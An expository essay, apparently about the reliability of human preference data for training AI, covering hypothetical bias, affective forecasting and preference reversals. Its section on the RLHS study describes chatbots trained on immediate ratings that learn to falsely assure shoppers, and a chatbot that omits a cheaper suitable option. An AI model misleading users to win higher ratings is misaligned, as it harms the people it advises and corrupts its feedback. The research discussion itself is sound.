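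Researchers could narrow the range if they knew what makes the factor large, but their findings conflict. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods than for public ones, as did Penn and Hu (2018) in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, which covered 131 studies. Foster and Burrows, whose study came out between those two, found more bias for private goods. Murphy and colleagues found that students exaggerated more than other adults, but nearly all the students had answered in laboratories or classrooms, so either the people or the setting could be responsible. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that students exaggerated less. Murphy and colleagues think such results will remain sensitive to the choice of statistical model until somebody develops a comprehensive theory of hypothetical bias.

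### Ways to reduce the bias

Researchers have also tried to get more accurate answers in the first place. With a *cheap-talk script*, the interviewer explains before the question that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys and asks the person to answer as if she really had to pay. With a *certainty follow-up*, the interviewer asks those who said yes how sure they are, and the researcher counts the unsure ones as no.

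The third remedy is to make the question *consequential*, so that people believe their answers may affect what happens. This does not guarantee honest answers. If a charity asks people whether they would donate to a new fund, they may say yes so that the fund goes ahead, then leave the donating to others. If a company asks whether they would buy a new product, they may say yes to have the option of buying it. A binding referendum on a tax-funded programme removes these motives. Everyone pays if the measure passes, so people do best by voting according to whether they think the programme is worth the cost.

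The remedies seem to help a good deal. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the mean ratio was 1.42 in comparisons that used a remedy and 2.52 in those that did not, and the medians were 1.08 and 1.58. However, researchers who used a remedy may also have designed better surveys in other ways, which may explain some of the difference. The remedies also worked better for private goods than for public ones. This is a drawback for AI developers, because the rules that a widely used system follows affect many people, much as public goods do.

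Little, Broadbent and Berrens (2012), in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, examined how often studies found any bias. Their data include many studies that only counted yes and no answers and so could not produce a ratio. Researchers reported a significant gap in about 60% of 225 comparisons from 96 studies. Certainty corrections lowered the estimated probability of a gap by 68 percentage points, and cheap talk lowered it by 44. Asking about a public good in a referendum lowered it by 31 points compared with asking a yes-or-no question about a private good, which fits the theory about consequential questions.

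Penn and Hu also found that cheap talk, certainty follow-ups and consequential questions reduced the bias, while auctions offered little advantage over an ordinary referendum question. But each person gives only one yes or no to a referendum question, and Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out that so little information can make the estimates imprecise and unreliable. Pairwise labels have the same limitation, which is one reason developers collect so many of them.

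The evidence is less clear on whether people's answers are less biased when they choose between products than when they name a price. Choice-based questions were associated with less bias in the analysis by Murphy and colleagues, and Penn and Hu found the same for choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite. They compared direct questions with indirect methods, in which people choose repeatedly among products with different features and prices and researchers infer a value from their choices. The indirect methods overstated real values by about 10 percentage points more than the direct questions did. Murphy and colleagues grouped such methods with simple yes-or-no votes, which may explain part of the difference. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it.

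A developer could easily add a cheap-talk script or a certainty question to a preference query, and could treat an answer as weaker evidence if the rater says she is unsure of it. Making the query consequential would be harder, because a contractor who labels hundreds of replies for a chatbot she never uses has little reason to think any one label will affect her.

The certainty correction also depends on knowing how people actually behave. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people say they would pay for a programme and then rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Counting only those who answer 7 or more leaves 45 people, a cutoff of 8 leaves 38, and a cutoff of 9 leaves 25. If 38 of the 60 would actually pay, 8 is the right cutoff. A researcher who cannot observe real payments has to take the cutoff from another study and hope it carries over.

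### When a biased answer gives the right ranking

An AI system that learns from comparisons may not need accurate prices. Suppose two options are worth $20 and $18 to someone. If she overstates both by a factor of 2, they become $40 and $36, and she still prefers the first. If she overstates the first by a factor of 1.2 and the second by a factor of 2, they become $24 and $36, and she prefers the second. So if people compare options by these inflated values, uniform bias doesn't change pairwise labels, but uneven bias can reverse them.

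Slightly uneven bias can reverse a close preference. The first option is worth 11% more than the second, so the preference reverses if the second option's factor is more than 11% larger than the first's.

If people exaggerate large sums more than small ones, as Murphy and colleagues found, the gaps between options widen but their order stays the same, provided that a higher true value always leads to a higher stated one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these judgments might then predict more one-sided choices than people really make, but it would still rank the options correctly.

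Problems arise when the bias depends on the kind of option. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that, in their basic scenario, direct questions overstate real willingness to pay by 9% for *convenience goods*, which people buy with little thought, and by 28% for *specialty goods*, which they take unusual trouble to find. Indirect methods overstate it by 19% and 40%, respectively.

If a convenience good is worth $20 to someone and a specialty good $18, these estimates imply that the person would value them at $21.80 and $23.04 when asked directly, reversing their order. Any specialty good with a true value between about $17 and $20 would wrongly appear to be worth more than the convenience good. If the specialty good were worth only $10, the answers would still give the right order. Uneven bias is therefore most likely to reverse the order when the options are close in value.

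Murphy and colleagues cite a comparison by Carson and others that found a correlation of 0.89 between hypothetical values and those inferred from what people do in markets. Constant exaggeration does not affect correlation, so this suggests that surveys often rank goods sensibly even when their prices are wrong. But such comparisons mostly concern familiar kinds of goods, and even when the correlation across many goods is high, surveys can put two goods of similar value in the wrong order.

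Answers to questions about what an AI system should do may be biased in one direction, because one option often sounds more virtuous. Arrow and colleagues were concerned that people would feel pressure to give an interviewer the "right" answer. Suppose a developer asks people to choose between a household robot that finishes its chores and one that stops them whenever an elderly neighbour needs help. Some people may overstate how much they want the second robot, as people overstate what they would give to a good cause, but they have no similar reason to overstate how much they want the first. Because the error affects only one option, it does not cancel out in the comparison.

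### Choices about harming others and admitting strangers

Psychologists have tested for this kind of error by giving people a real chance to harm someone. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave some participants £20 and let them give up part of it to spare another person painful electric shocks. Participants who only imagined the choice said they would give up much more than the others actually did. As in studies of charitable giving, people overstated how selfless they would be.

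As the researchers then added more context from the real version to the hypothetical one, people's answers moved steadily closer to what people did in the real version. This supports the view that hypothetical answers can be improved and suggests that some of the error comes from descriptions that give too little context. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a similar objection to tests that ask AI models how they would act in a briefly described scenario.

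The experiment with mice, by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, poses a harder problem for correction. Participants who made the decision hypothetically were about twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as those who made it for real. If this ratio were stable, a researcher could estimate the number of real refusals by halving the number of hypothetical ones. However, this would not show which hypothetical refusals would change if the decision were real, and participants' answers to standard dilemmas did not help with this. The corrected total is enough for a developer who only wants to know what share of people would make a given choice, but not for one who wants a system to learn what a particular user would choose.

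In a published reply, Plunkett and Greene argued that the researchers had overlooked evidence linking hypothetical judgements to behaviour, and that trolley dilemmas are best used to study how people think about moral problems. The objection has some force, because the standard dilemmas differed from the mouse experiment in more than being hypothetical. They usually concern human lives, and a person may have one view about sacrificing people and another about shocking mice. The dilemmas' failure to predict behaviour in the experiment therefore does not show that a hypothetical question about the mice would have failed. The positive result in *Beyond Hypotheticals* also counts against a general conclusion that hypothetical judgements do not predict behaviour.

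The most encouraging evidence comes from a comparison with real votes. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens, and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed a sample from the same population descriptions of invented applicants who varied in the same characteristics, such as country of origin, and asked respondents whom they would accept. They then compared each characteristic's effect on the survey answers with its effect on the real votes.

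The survey reproduced the real effects well. The best version showed people two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within about 2 percentage points of the real effects. This is good news for developers, who mostly use comparisons of this kind. The researchers needed no calibration factor, even though people might have been expected to hide their prejudices on this topic.

However, the study tested relative value, or how much each characteristic changed people's support. A survey could pass this test and still overstate how many applicants voters would accept. The decision was also familiar, since Swiss citizens often vote in referendums and some had voted on applicants like these. The survey gave them roughly the information a voter would have had. Few people have comparable experience deciding whether a driverless train should switch tracks.

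### The missing benchmark

Each calibration factor comes from a case in which researchers could observe the real choice. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that measuring real willingness to pay requires a finished product that people can buy, so companies use hypothetical questions while a product is still in development. A company can check its forecast after the launch. Arrow and colleagues recognized that passive-use values can't be checked this way, because there is never a purchase to compare with the answer, and they called for tests on substitutes. In one such test, researchers would survey people about whether they would pay for a public project, then compare the answers with the result of a real referendum on it.

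Using a correction factor from existing products for new ones assumes that the bias is the same for both. Schmidt and Bijmolt's results support this on one point. They expected people to exaggerate more about innovations than about established products, because people would be less sure what an innovation was worth to them. The raw average overstatement was about 26% for innovations and 19% for other products, but novelty made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for other differences between the studies. A factor from existing products might therefore work for new ones.

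However, these innovations were new products people could buy, each with a price and a fairly clear use. The higher bias for specialty goods suggests that the factor changes when people find it hard to judge what something is worth to them. The meta-analysis that found task familiarity useful for predicting hypothetical bias suggests the same. Unfamiliar situations are likely to be hard to judge, so a developer has reason to doubt that a factor measured in everyday cases will apply to them.

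Before deployment, a developer can check hypothetical answers against real choices in similar but less serious situations. A company that plans to put an assistant into hospitals could ask nurses which alarms they would want it to silence, then compare their answers with what they do when they control the alarms during a trial. If the nurses consistently overstate their tolerance for alarms by the same amount, the company could correct their later answers about alarms. It could not use the same correction for answers about whether the assistant should disobey a doctor to save a patient. To correct those, the company would need to observe people making that decision, and the hospitals have not yet given the assistant the chance to disobey.

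## The view that people mispredict their own reactions

Economists correct hypothetical answers by comparing them with real choices, but a real choice can also rest on a mistake. Suppose someone says she would pay $30,000 for a new car, and then pays it, because she expects the car to delight her for years. Within a month she hardly notices it. Her calibration factor is 1 because she paid what she said she would, yet her answer and her purchase both came from the same wrong prediction about her feelings.

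*Affective forecasting* is predicting how one will feel about a future event. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have done much of the research on it. In their view, a person's answer about a future event can be right or wrong because she will have a definite reaction to it, but she often predicts that reaction badly. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, say that people are usually good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

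### Why people expect events to matter more than they do

People sometimes underestimate their future reactions. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. More often, people overestimate how strongly or how long a future event will affect their feelings, an error Wilson and Gilbert call *impact bias*.

In one experiment, college students predicted how happy they would be a year later if the university randomly assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference on a seven-point scale of overall happiness, but a year later students in the two kinds of dormitory were almost equally happy. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) calculated the size of the error by dividing the gap between predicted and reported feelings by the typical spread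 of people's answers. The result for the dormitory research was about 1.0, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

Wilson and Gilbert propose two main causes. The first is *focalism*, which means that people overestimate how much they will think about the event and forget how many other things will occupy them. A football fan who imagines her team winning leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers had fans think about everything else they would be doing in the days after a game, the fans' predictions became more moderate but were still too extreme.

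The second cause is that people underestimate how well they will cope. After something unexpected happens, people look for an explanation, and once they have one, the event seems more ordinary and affects them less. When the event is bad, they also rationalise it. In one experiment, participants who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a whole team had, presumably because it is easier to dismiss one person's opinion. The participants who made predictions did not foresee this difference. People don't notice much of this coping, so they are unlikely to account for it in their predictions.

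If this is right, forecasts should be especially poor for situations that seem strange in advance. Wilson and Gilbert write that patients with severe digestive disorders may make worse treatment decisions because they underestimate how quickly they would get used to an ostomy bag. Preference queries could have the same problem. Someone asked whether a robot should bathe her in old age will probably imagine the embarrassment of the first bath, and may find it much harder to imagine how the hundredth would feel.

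### A question that people misread

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine that an event has happened and to rate how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Once the event has happened and the time has passed, the researchers ask them how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. The two questions have the same wording so that the answers are comparable.

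Levine and colleagues argued that people interpret the question about how they will feel differently from the later question about how they do feel. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing an election takes "in general, how happy will you feel?" to mean "how happy will you feel about losing?" When she is asked the second question, nobody has mentioned the election, and she may be thinking about something else. This differs from focalism, in which a person understands the question but predicts wrongly, because her prediction may be correct for the question she thought she was asked.

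People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their general mood. In a study that Levine and colleagues cite, people kept electronic diaries of their emotions for several days before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday emotions were much the same as before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks.

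Levine and colleagues tested their argument with the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if Obama won. The researchers asked half of them how they would feel in general and half how they would feel about the result. The wording made little difference, with Obama's supporters predicting 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicting 3.01 and 3.06.

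A few days after Obama won, the researchers again asked half of each group about their feelings in general and half about their feelings about the result. The students asked about their feelings in general showed the usual impact bias, with an effect size of 0.48 among Obama's supporters and 1.44 among McCain's. Among those asked about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

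In a follow-up, 200 students answered one of the two forecasting questions about the next election and then chose between descriptions of what the question meant. Most of those who had seen the general question said they had taken it to be about the election (75% with one pair of descriptions, 81% with another). These students also predicted stronger feelings than those who read the question correctly.

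The researchers then tried to prevent the misreading. Two weeks before an exam, they asked students how happy they would be in general if their grade was lower than they expected. They first asked half of the students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so these students had less reason to take the general question as another way of asking about the grade.

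Most of the students got a lower grade than they expected. Those who did not see the extra questions predicted a happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who saw them predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63, so the extra questions removed about two-thirds of the error. Some of the remaining third may be impact bias, but some may still come from misreading. In a separate group of students, 57% to 63% of those who did not see the extra questions took the general question to be about the grade, compared with 32% to 39% of those who did, depending on how the researchers worded the choices. Predicted and reported feelings about the grade itself averaged 4.34 and 4.04, a difference that was not statistically significant.

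Levine and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They sorted the studies by whether researchers asked people how they felt in general or how they felt about the event, and whether they asked immediately or after a delay. The impact bias was large only when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay.

### Wilson and Gilbert's reply

Wilson and Gilbert argued in response, in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), that the meta-analysis omitted many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, miscoded some of the studies it included, and pooled conditions that researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. They also said the new experiments were open to other explanations.

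The answer, by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, gives the estimates with some of the critics' changes. They made the most difference where researchers had asked about the event itself:

| How researchers asked about the actual feelings | Effect size in 2012 | With the critics' changes |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | |
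| In general, immediately | 0.16 | |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The last two rows contain only seven studies each, so a few coding decisions can change their results substantially. One disputed study asked students to predict both their positive and their negative emotions during spring break. Wilson and Gilbert counted the vacation as a good event when students predicted positive emotions and as a bad event when they predicted negative ones, so exaggerating either counted as impact bias. This is a reasonable reading of the term. Levine and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert had applied this rule only to this study, and that applying it everywhere would have reversed the impact bias in many of Wilson and Gilbert's best-known experiments.

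The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediately". In a 1998 experiment, Gilbert and others asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper story about a child's death. The people who read the story answered two questions about its style before rating their feelings, and they felt less bad than the forecasters had predicted. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call such a short gap a delay, since the readers must still have been thinking about the child.

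Levine and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment and varied the gap between reading the story and rating one's feelings. Forecasters predicted an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale of feeling bad. People who rated their feelings directly after reading the story averaged 4.33, those who first answered the questions about style averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So a gap of two minutes was enough to produce a large apparent error. Even without a gap, the forecasts were on average 0.59 points too high. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 90 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small exaggeration.

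Wilson and Gilbert suspected that focalism could also explain the misreading, because people who expect an event to affect them greatly will focus on it and so take the question to be about it. Levine and colleagues checked whether students who cared more about the election were more likely to misread the question, and found no significant relationship. They also pointed out that the extra questions in the exam experiment mentioned only the grade, so those questions could hardly have drawn students' attention to the rest of their lives.

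Each side had accepted part of the other's case. Levine and colleagues agreed that people overestimate how much events affect their general well-being, that clarifying the question reduces this error but does not eliminate it, and that their meta-analysis could not show what causes the error. They also agreed that people sometimes misjudge the strength of their feelings about an event. Gilbert's group had suggested in 1998 that people may be fairly good at predicting how strong a feeling will be at its peak, immediately after an event. But in 2013 Wilson and Gilbert still held that people overestimate both the strength and the duration of their feelings.

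On this evidence, the narrower claim by Levine and colleagues looks right. When they changed only the question in the election and exam experiments, the error shrank or disappeared. Their stronger conclusion, that people predict very accurately how strongly they will feel about events, is less secure because it relies heavily on those two experiments, and the critics' version of the meta-analysis still shows a moderate exaggeration.

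### Strength, frequency and mood

Later work measured the different kinds of forecast separately. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, asked 643 students to predict how strongly they would feel about an exam grade, how often they would feel that way, and how much the grade would affect their mood. Two days after getting their grades, the students answered the same questions about their actual feelings. On nine-point scales, they had overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.36 points, the effect on their mood by 0.55 and the frequency by 1.16. The overestimate was 2.02 on the traditional question about feelings in general.

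The researchers repeated this with 706 people around the 2016 US election, on scales that ran to 11 instead of 9. On average, participants' predictions of how strong their feelings would be were off by only 0.04 points, but they overestimated how often they would have those feelings by 1.37 points and the effect on their mood by 1.25. The error about mood grew from 0.84 points in the week of the election to 1.76 three weeks later, as one would expect if people fail to foresee that they will adapt.

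A person can correctly predict how bad something will feel and still choose wrongly because she misjudges how often she will feel it. Suppose she is choosing between two household robots, one that will break a family heirloom and one that will beep annoyingly whenever it finishes a task. She rates the badness of the loss at 8 and of the beeping at 2, and she expects to feel the loss on 30 days of the coming year and the beeping on 100. Multiplying badness by days gives 240 for the loss and 200 for the beeping, so she chooses the robot that beeps. Both ratings are correct, and she does hear the beeping on 100 days, but she would have thought about the heirloom on only 10, for a total of 80, so the other robot would have been better for her.

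She might object that adding up bad days is a poor way to measure what the heirloom is worth to her. Levine and colleagues make a similar point about parents who have lost a child. Years later, their everyday mood may be about the same as before the death, and they may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it. That does not mean they should worry less about their other children playing in traffic. A developer who checked people's labels against their average mood a year after the event would have to treat the parents' fear as a forecasting error. Whether the fear is an error depends on what the system is supposed to learn, and an experiment on affective forecasting cannot settle that.

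### Exaggerated forecasts in the right order

All these errors concern *absolute accuracy*, which is how close a predicted feeling is to the actual one. Forecasts can also have *relative accuracy*, which Lench and colleagues define as how well people can predict their reactions relative to those of other people. If three friends predict 9, 7 and 5 for their happiness after a holiday and later report 7, 5 and 3, every prediction was two points too high, but the predictions put the friends in the right order.

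Researchers usually measure relative accuracy by the correlation between predicted and reported feelings. Levine and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling (2012) found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, then when two people predict different reactions, the one who predicts the stronger reaction actually has it about 59% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

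The correlation also varies with the question and the event. In the 2008 election experiment, it was 0.30 for people who reported their feelings in general and 0.89 for people who reported their feelings about the result. But the 0.89 combines supporters of both candidates, and almost anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's. Judging by how widely the predictions varied, that difference alone would produce a correlation of a little over 0.5. The higher figure suggests that people within each camp could also predict their own reactions fairly well.

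In the exam experiment, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues think this is because most students were grouped together as getting a lower grade than they expected, whether they were slightly disappointed or failed the exam. The students could not have predicted how they would feel about a grade without knowing what it would be.

None of these correlations shows directly how well a person would answer a preference query that asks her to compare two options. Such a query needs her to put her own reactions to the two options in the right order, whereas the correlations compare the reactions of different people to one event. Suppose Ann and Ben each predict how happy they would be with two chatbots, X and Y, and then try both:

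| | Predicted with X | Predicted with Y | Actual with X | Actual with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If Ann and Ben each predict how happy they would be with chatbots X and Y, Ann may predict more happiness than Ben for each chatbot and turn out to be happier with each. A researcher who studied either chatbot alone would then find perfect relative accuracy. But if both predicted that they would prefer X and actually preferred Y, a reward model trained on their predicted comparisons would learn the wrong ranking. Conversely, if people use the rating scale very differently, the correlation across people between predicted and actual happiness may be close to zero even though each person correctly predicts how she will rank her own options.

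Some of the research that Wilson and Gilbert describe concerns how people rank options. In one study, researchers gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, the students were in a better mood if the card made it hard to tell why they had received the money, although other students predicted the opposite. Similarly, people often prefer to buy clothes that they can return, but tend to be happier with a purchase they cannot undo, because they make the best of it. People also expected losing a gamble to affect them more than winning it, but the two effects were about equally strong.

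These findings show that people can rank their own reactions wrongly, even in simple situations, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong. Most comparisons are probably easier. People seem to get the order wrong when one option sets off a process they do not foresee, such as adapting to it or rationalising it, and the other does not. As with hypothetical bias, an error can reverse the ranking only if it differs between options.

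The students in the dormitory experiment may have been right that they would prefer the better dormitory, even if only slightly. But if they had been choosing between it and a cheaper one, their exaggerated forecasts could have led them to pay too much. An AI system that has to trade an outcome off against money, time or risk needs to know how much better it is than the alternative, as well as which of the two is better.

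### Rating a chatbot before the results are in

Developers often ask people to rate a conversation with a chatbot as soon as it ends. A user who asked what to buy does not yet know whether the advice was good, so her rating depends on her prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations.

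Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A television with it is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1. Her rating immediately after the conversation is roughly

Σ P(outcome, according to the shopper) × value of the outcome

If the chatbot truthfully says that the shop has not listed the resolution, she might think there is a 50% chance of 8K and give a rating of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it falsely assures her that the television has 8K, she might think the chance is 95% and give a rating of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A chatbot trained on these ratings will learn to give false assurances.

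*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that a person gives after seeing the outcome, whether real or simulated. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice would sometimes be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to predict what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen as a result. The evaluator sees this before giving a rating. The rating is then roughly

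Σ P(outcome, according to the simulator) × value of the outcome

If the simulator gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the expected rating after the user buys it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whatever the chatbot told her. The true chance may be 40%, but as long as the simulator's prediction does not depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot cannot raise its ratings by misleading her about the television.

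Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised customers about products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. For training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit with a score called true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item that doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

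In one experiment with the product task, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice mostly led customers to buy the wrong thing, and its true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, which predicted outcomes less accurately, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

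They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
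|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings did not distinguish the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and how well the purchase turned out. More ratings of the same kind would therefore not have revealed the problem.

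The evidence has some limits. The purchases were imaginary, and the participants chose from a few fixed questions and read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. A language model produced the training labels. The researchers compared its judgments with those of 30 people in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority in all ten, but that could also happen if the true rate of agreement were only 80% or 90%.

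The method can also leave the chatbot able to mislead people in a different way, by not mentioning better options. In the main version of RLHS, the evaluator only learns about the option that the customer chose. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The customer had no reason to complain, because the simulation never showed her the cheaper machine.

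### Predicting the outcome and predicting the feeling

A rating after a conversation can be wrong because the user mispredicts what will happen, or because she mispredicts how she will feel about it. The shopper with the wrong television made the first kind of mistake. The students who expected a good dormitory to make them happy made the second, because they knew which dormitory they were imagining but misjudged how they would feel living there. Hindsight simulation is designed to correct the first kind. The evaluator learns whether the television has 8K resolution, but not whether she will care about it after a month.

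Liang and colleagues prove that feedback on a long enough simulated future comes arbitrarily close to feedback on the whole future, but the proof assumes that the evaluator chooses between outcomes according to their actual value to her, with some random error. Wilson and Gilbert's work casts doubt on this assumption for events whose effects wear off. The true utility score does not test the assumption, because it depends on a requirement the researchers assigned, not on anyone's feelings.

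A simulation could make the second kind of mistake worse by drawing the evaluator's attention to one consequence, because people who focus this way forget about everything else in their lives. In the human study, participants gave their second rating right after learning whether the item met the requirement, when any disappointment was probably strongest. A developer could counteract this by simulating an ordinary day several weeks later, with the television as one small part of it. This would resemble the exercise that moderated the football fans' predictions, but the simulator would have to predict how people adapt, which is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution.

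Developers can also ask clearer questions. "How happy would you be with a robot that monitors your sleep?" could be about how the respondent would feel whenever she thought about the robot or about her mood in general. The experiments by Levine and colleagues suggest that many people would answer the first question even if the developer meant the second. Asking separately how strong a feeling would be, how often it would occur and how it would affect the respondent's mood would at least show which prediction the label contains.

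However, people may predict the strength of their feelings less well in unfamiliar situations than they did in the experiments. Levine and colleagues suggest that people make these predictions well partly because they remember the peaks of similar past experiences. Students have received many exam grades and have seen candidates win and lose before. Someone imagining her first ride in a driverless car has no such memory, and may have to rely on what she remembers of taxi rides or films.

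The human study in *RLHS* compares people's reactions to an AI system before and after they learned something about the results. The average rating for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point in a few minutes. But the participants did not predict their later ratings, and the researchers did not follow them for long enough to see them adapt. To measure forecasts about AI systems as psychologists measure forecasts about exams, researchers would have to ask people how they expected to feel about a companion chatbot or a driverless car, let them use it for some weeks, and then ask how they actually felt. Each participant would need to use at least two systems, because a comparison label is accurate only if it ranks the systems correctly.

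## The view that preferences are formed by the question

In the view of Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, John Payne and other researchers on decision-making, people often have no stored preference to report when a choice is complex or new. They instead assemble a *constructed preference* while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Such an answer may have no definite value or future reaction to match, and without one, economists and psychologists can't call it biased or mistaken.

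Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether a hospital's AI system should give patients bad news before a doctor can see them. If he has just asked her about honesty, she may think of the patients' right to know and say yes. If he has just asked about loneliness, she may picture someone reading the news alone and say no. Both answers are sincere, and there may be no true value that a calibration factor could correct them toward.

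The theory allows for settled preferences. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years already knows whether she likes it. Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably also have stable preferences between two chatbot replies when one is clearly better, but they are more doubtful that judgments of political neutrality, harmfulness or controversial advice are stable.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

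The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its average payoff is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
- The risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its average payoff is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

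If a person's choices and prices come from the same underlying values, she should set a higher price on the bet she would rather play. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they set a higher price on the risky one. When they had chosen the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 6% of the time. Choosing one bet but setting a higher price on the other is called a *preference reversal*.

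This inconsistency can cost people money. On average, the students priced the risky bets $3.56 above their average payoff. Suppose a student values the risky bet at $7.50 and the safe one at $3.90, but would rather play the safe one. A researcher could sell him the risky bet for $7.50, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.90. The student would be $3.60 poorer without having played either bet, and the researcher could repeat the trades.

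Carelessness might seem to explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by supposing that every student has a true preference and sometimes misreports it. Let p be the probability that he truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability that he makes the wrong choice, and s the probability that he prices the bets in the wrong order. Then

P(chooses safe, prices risky higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

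P(chooses risky, prices safe higher) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.27 or more in each of the three experiments, but it cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. When p is one half, the two formulas are equal, so both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, however, the first kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the second 3.1%. Random error cannot produce such a large difference. The students were also not indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not.

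Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people evaluate a bet differently when they price it than when they choose between bets. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment, but the risky bet's $16 needs a lot. When people choose, they have no such starting point, because they can compare the two bets feature by feature.

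The second experiment supports this explanation. Across 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets. The ratio of possible winnings affected the prices but had almost no effect on the choices. This time participants gave buying prices, which are usually lower than selling prices, and the share of safe-bet choices followed by a reversal fell to 51%.

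Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in *The causes of preference reversal* that the main cause of reversals was overpricing of risky bets. This complicates the case for constructed preferences. If prices are the distorted answers, a person might have a stable preference that her choices reflect fairly well. Reversals prove that at least one way of asking distorts the answer, but they don't prove that she had no preference before she was asked.

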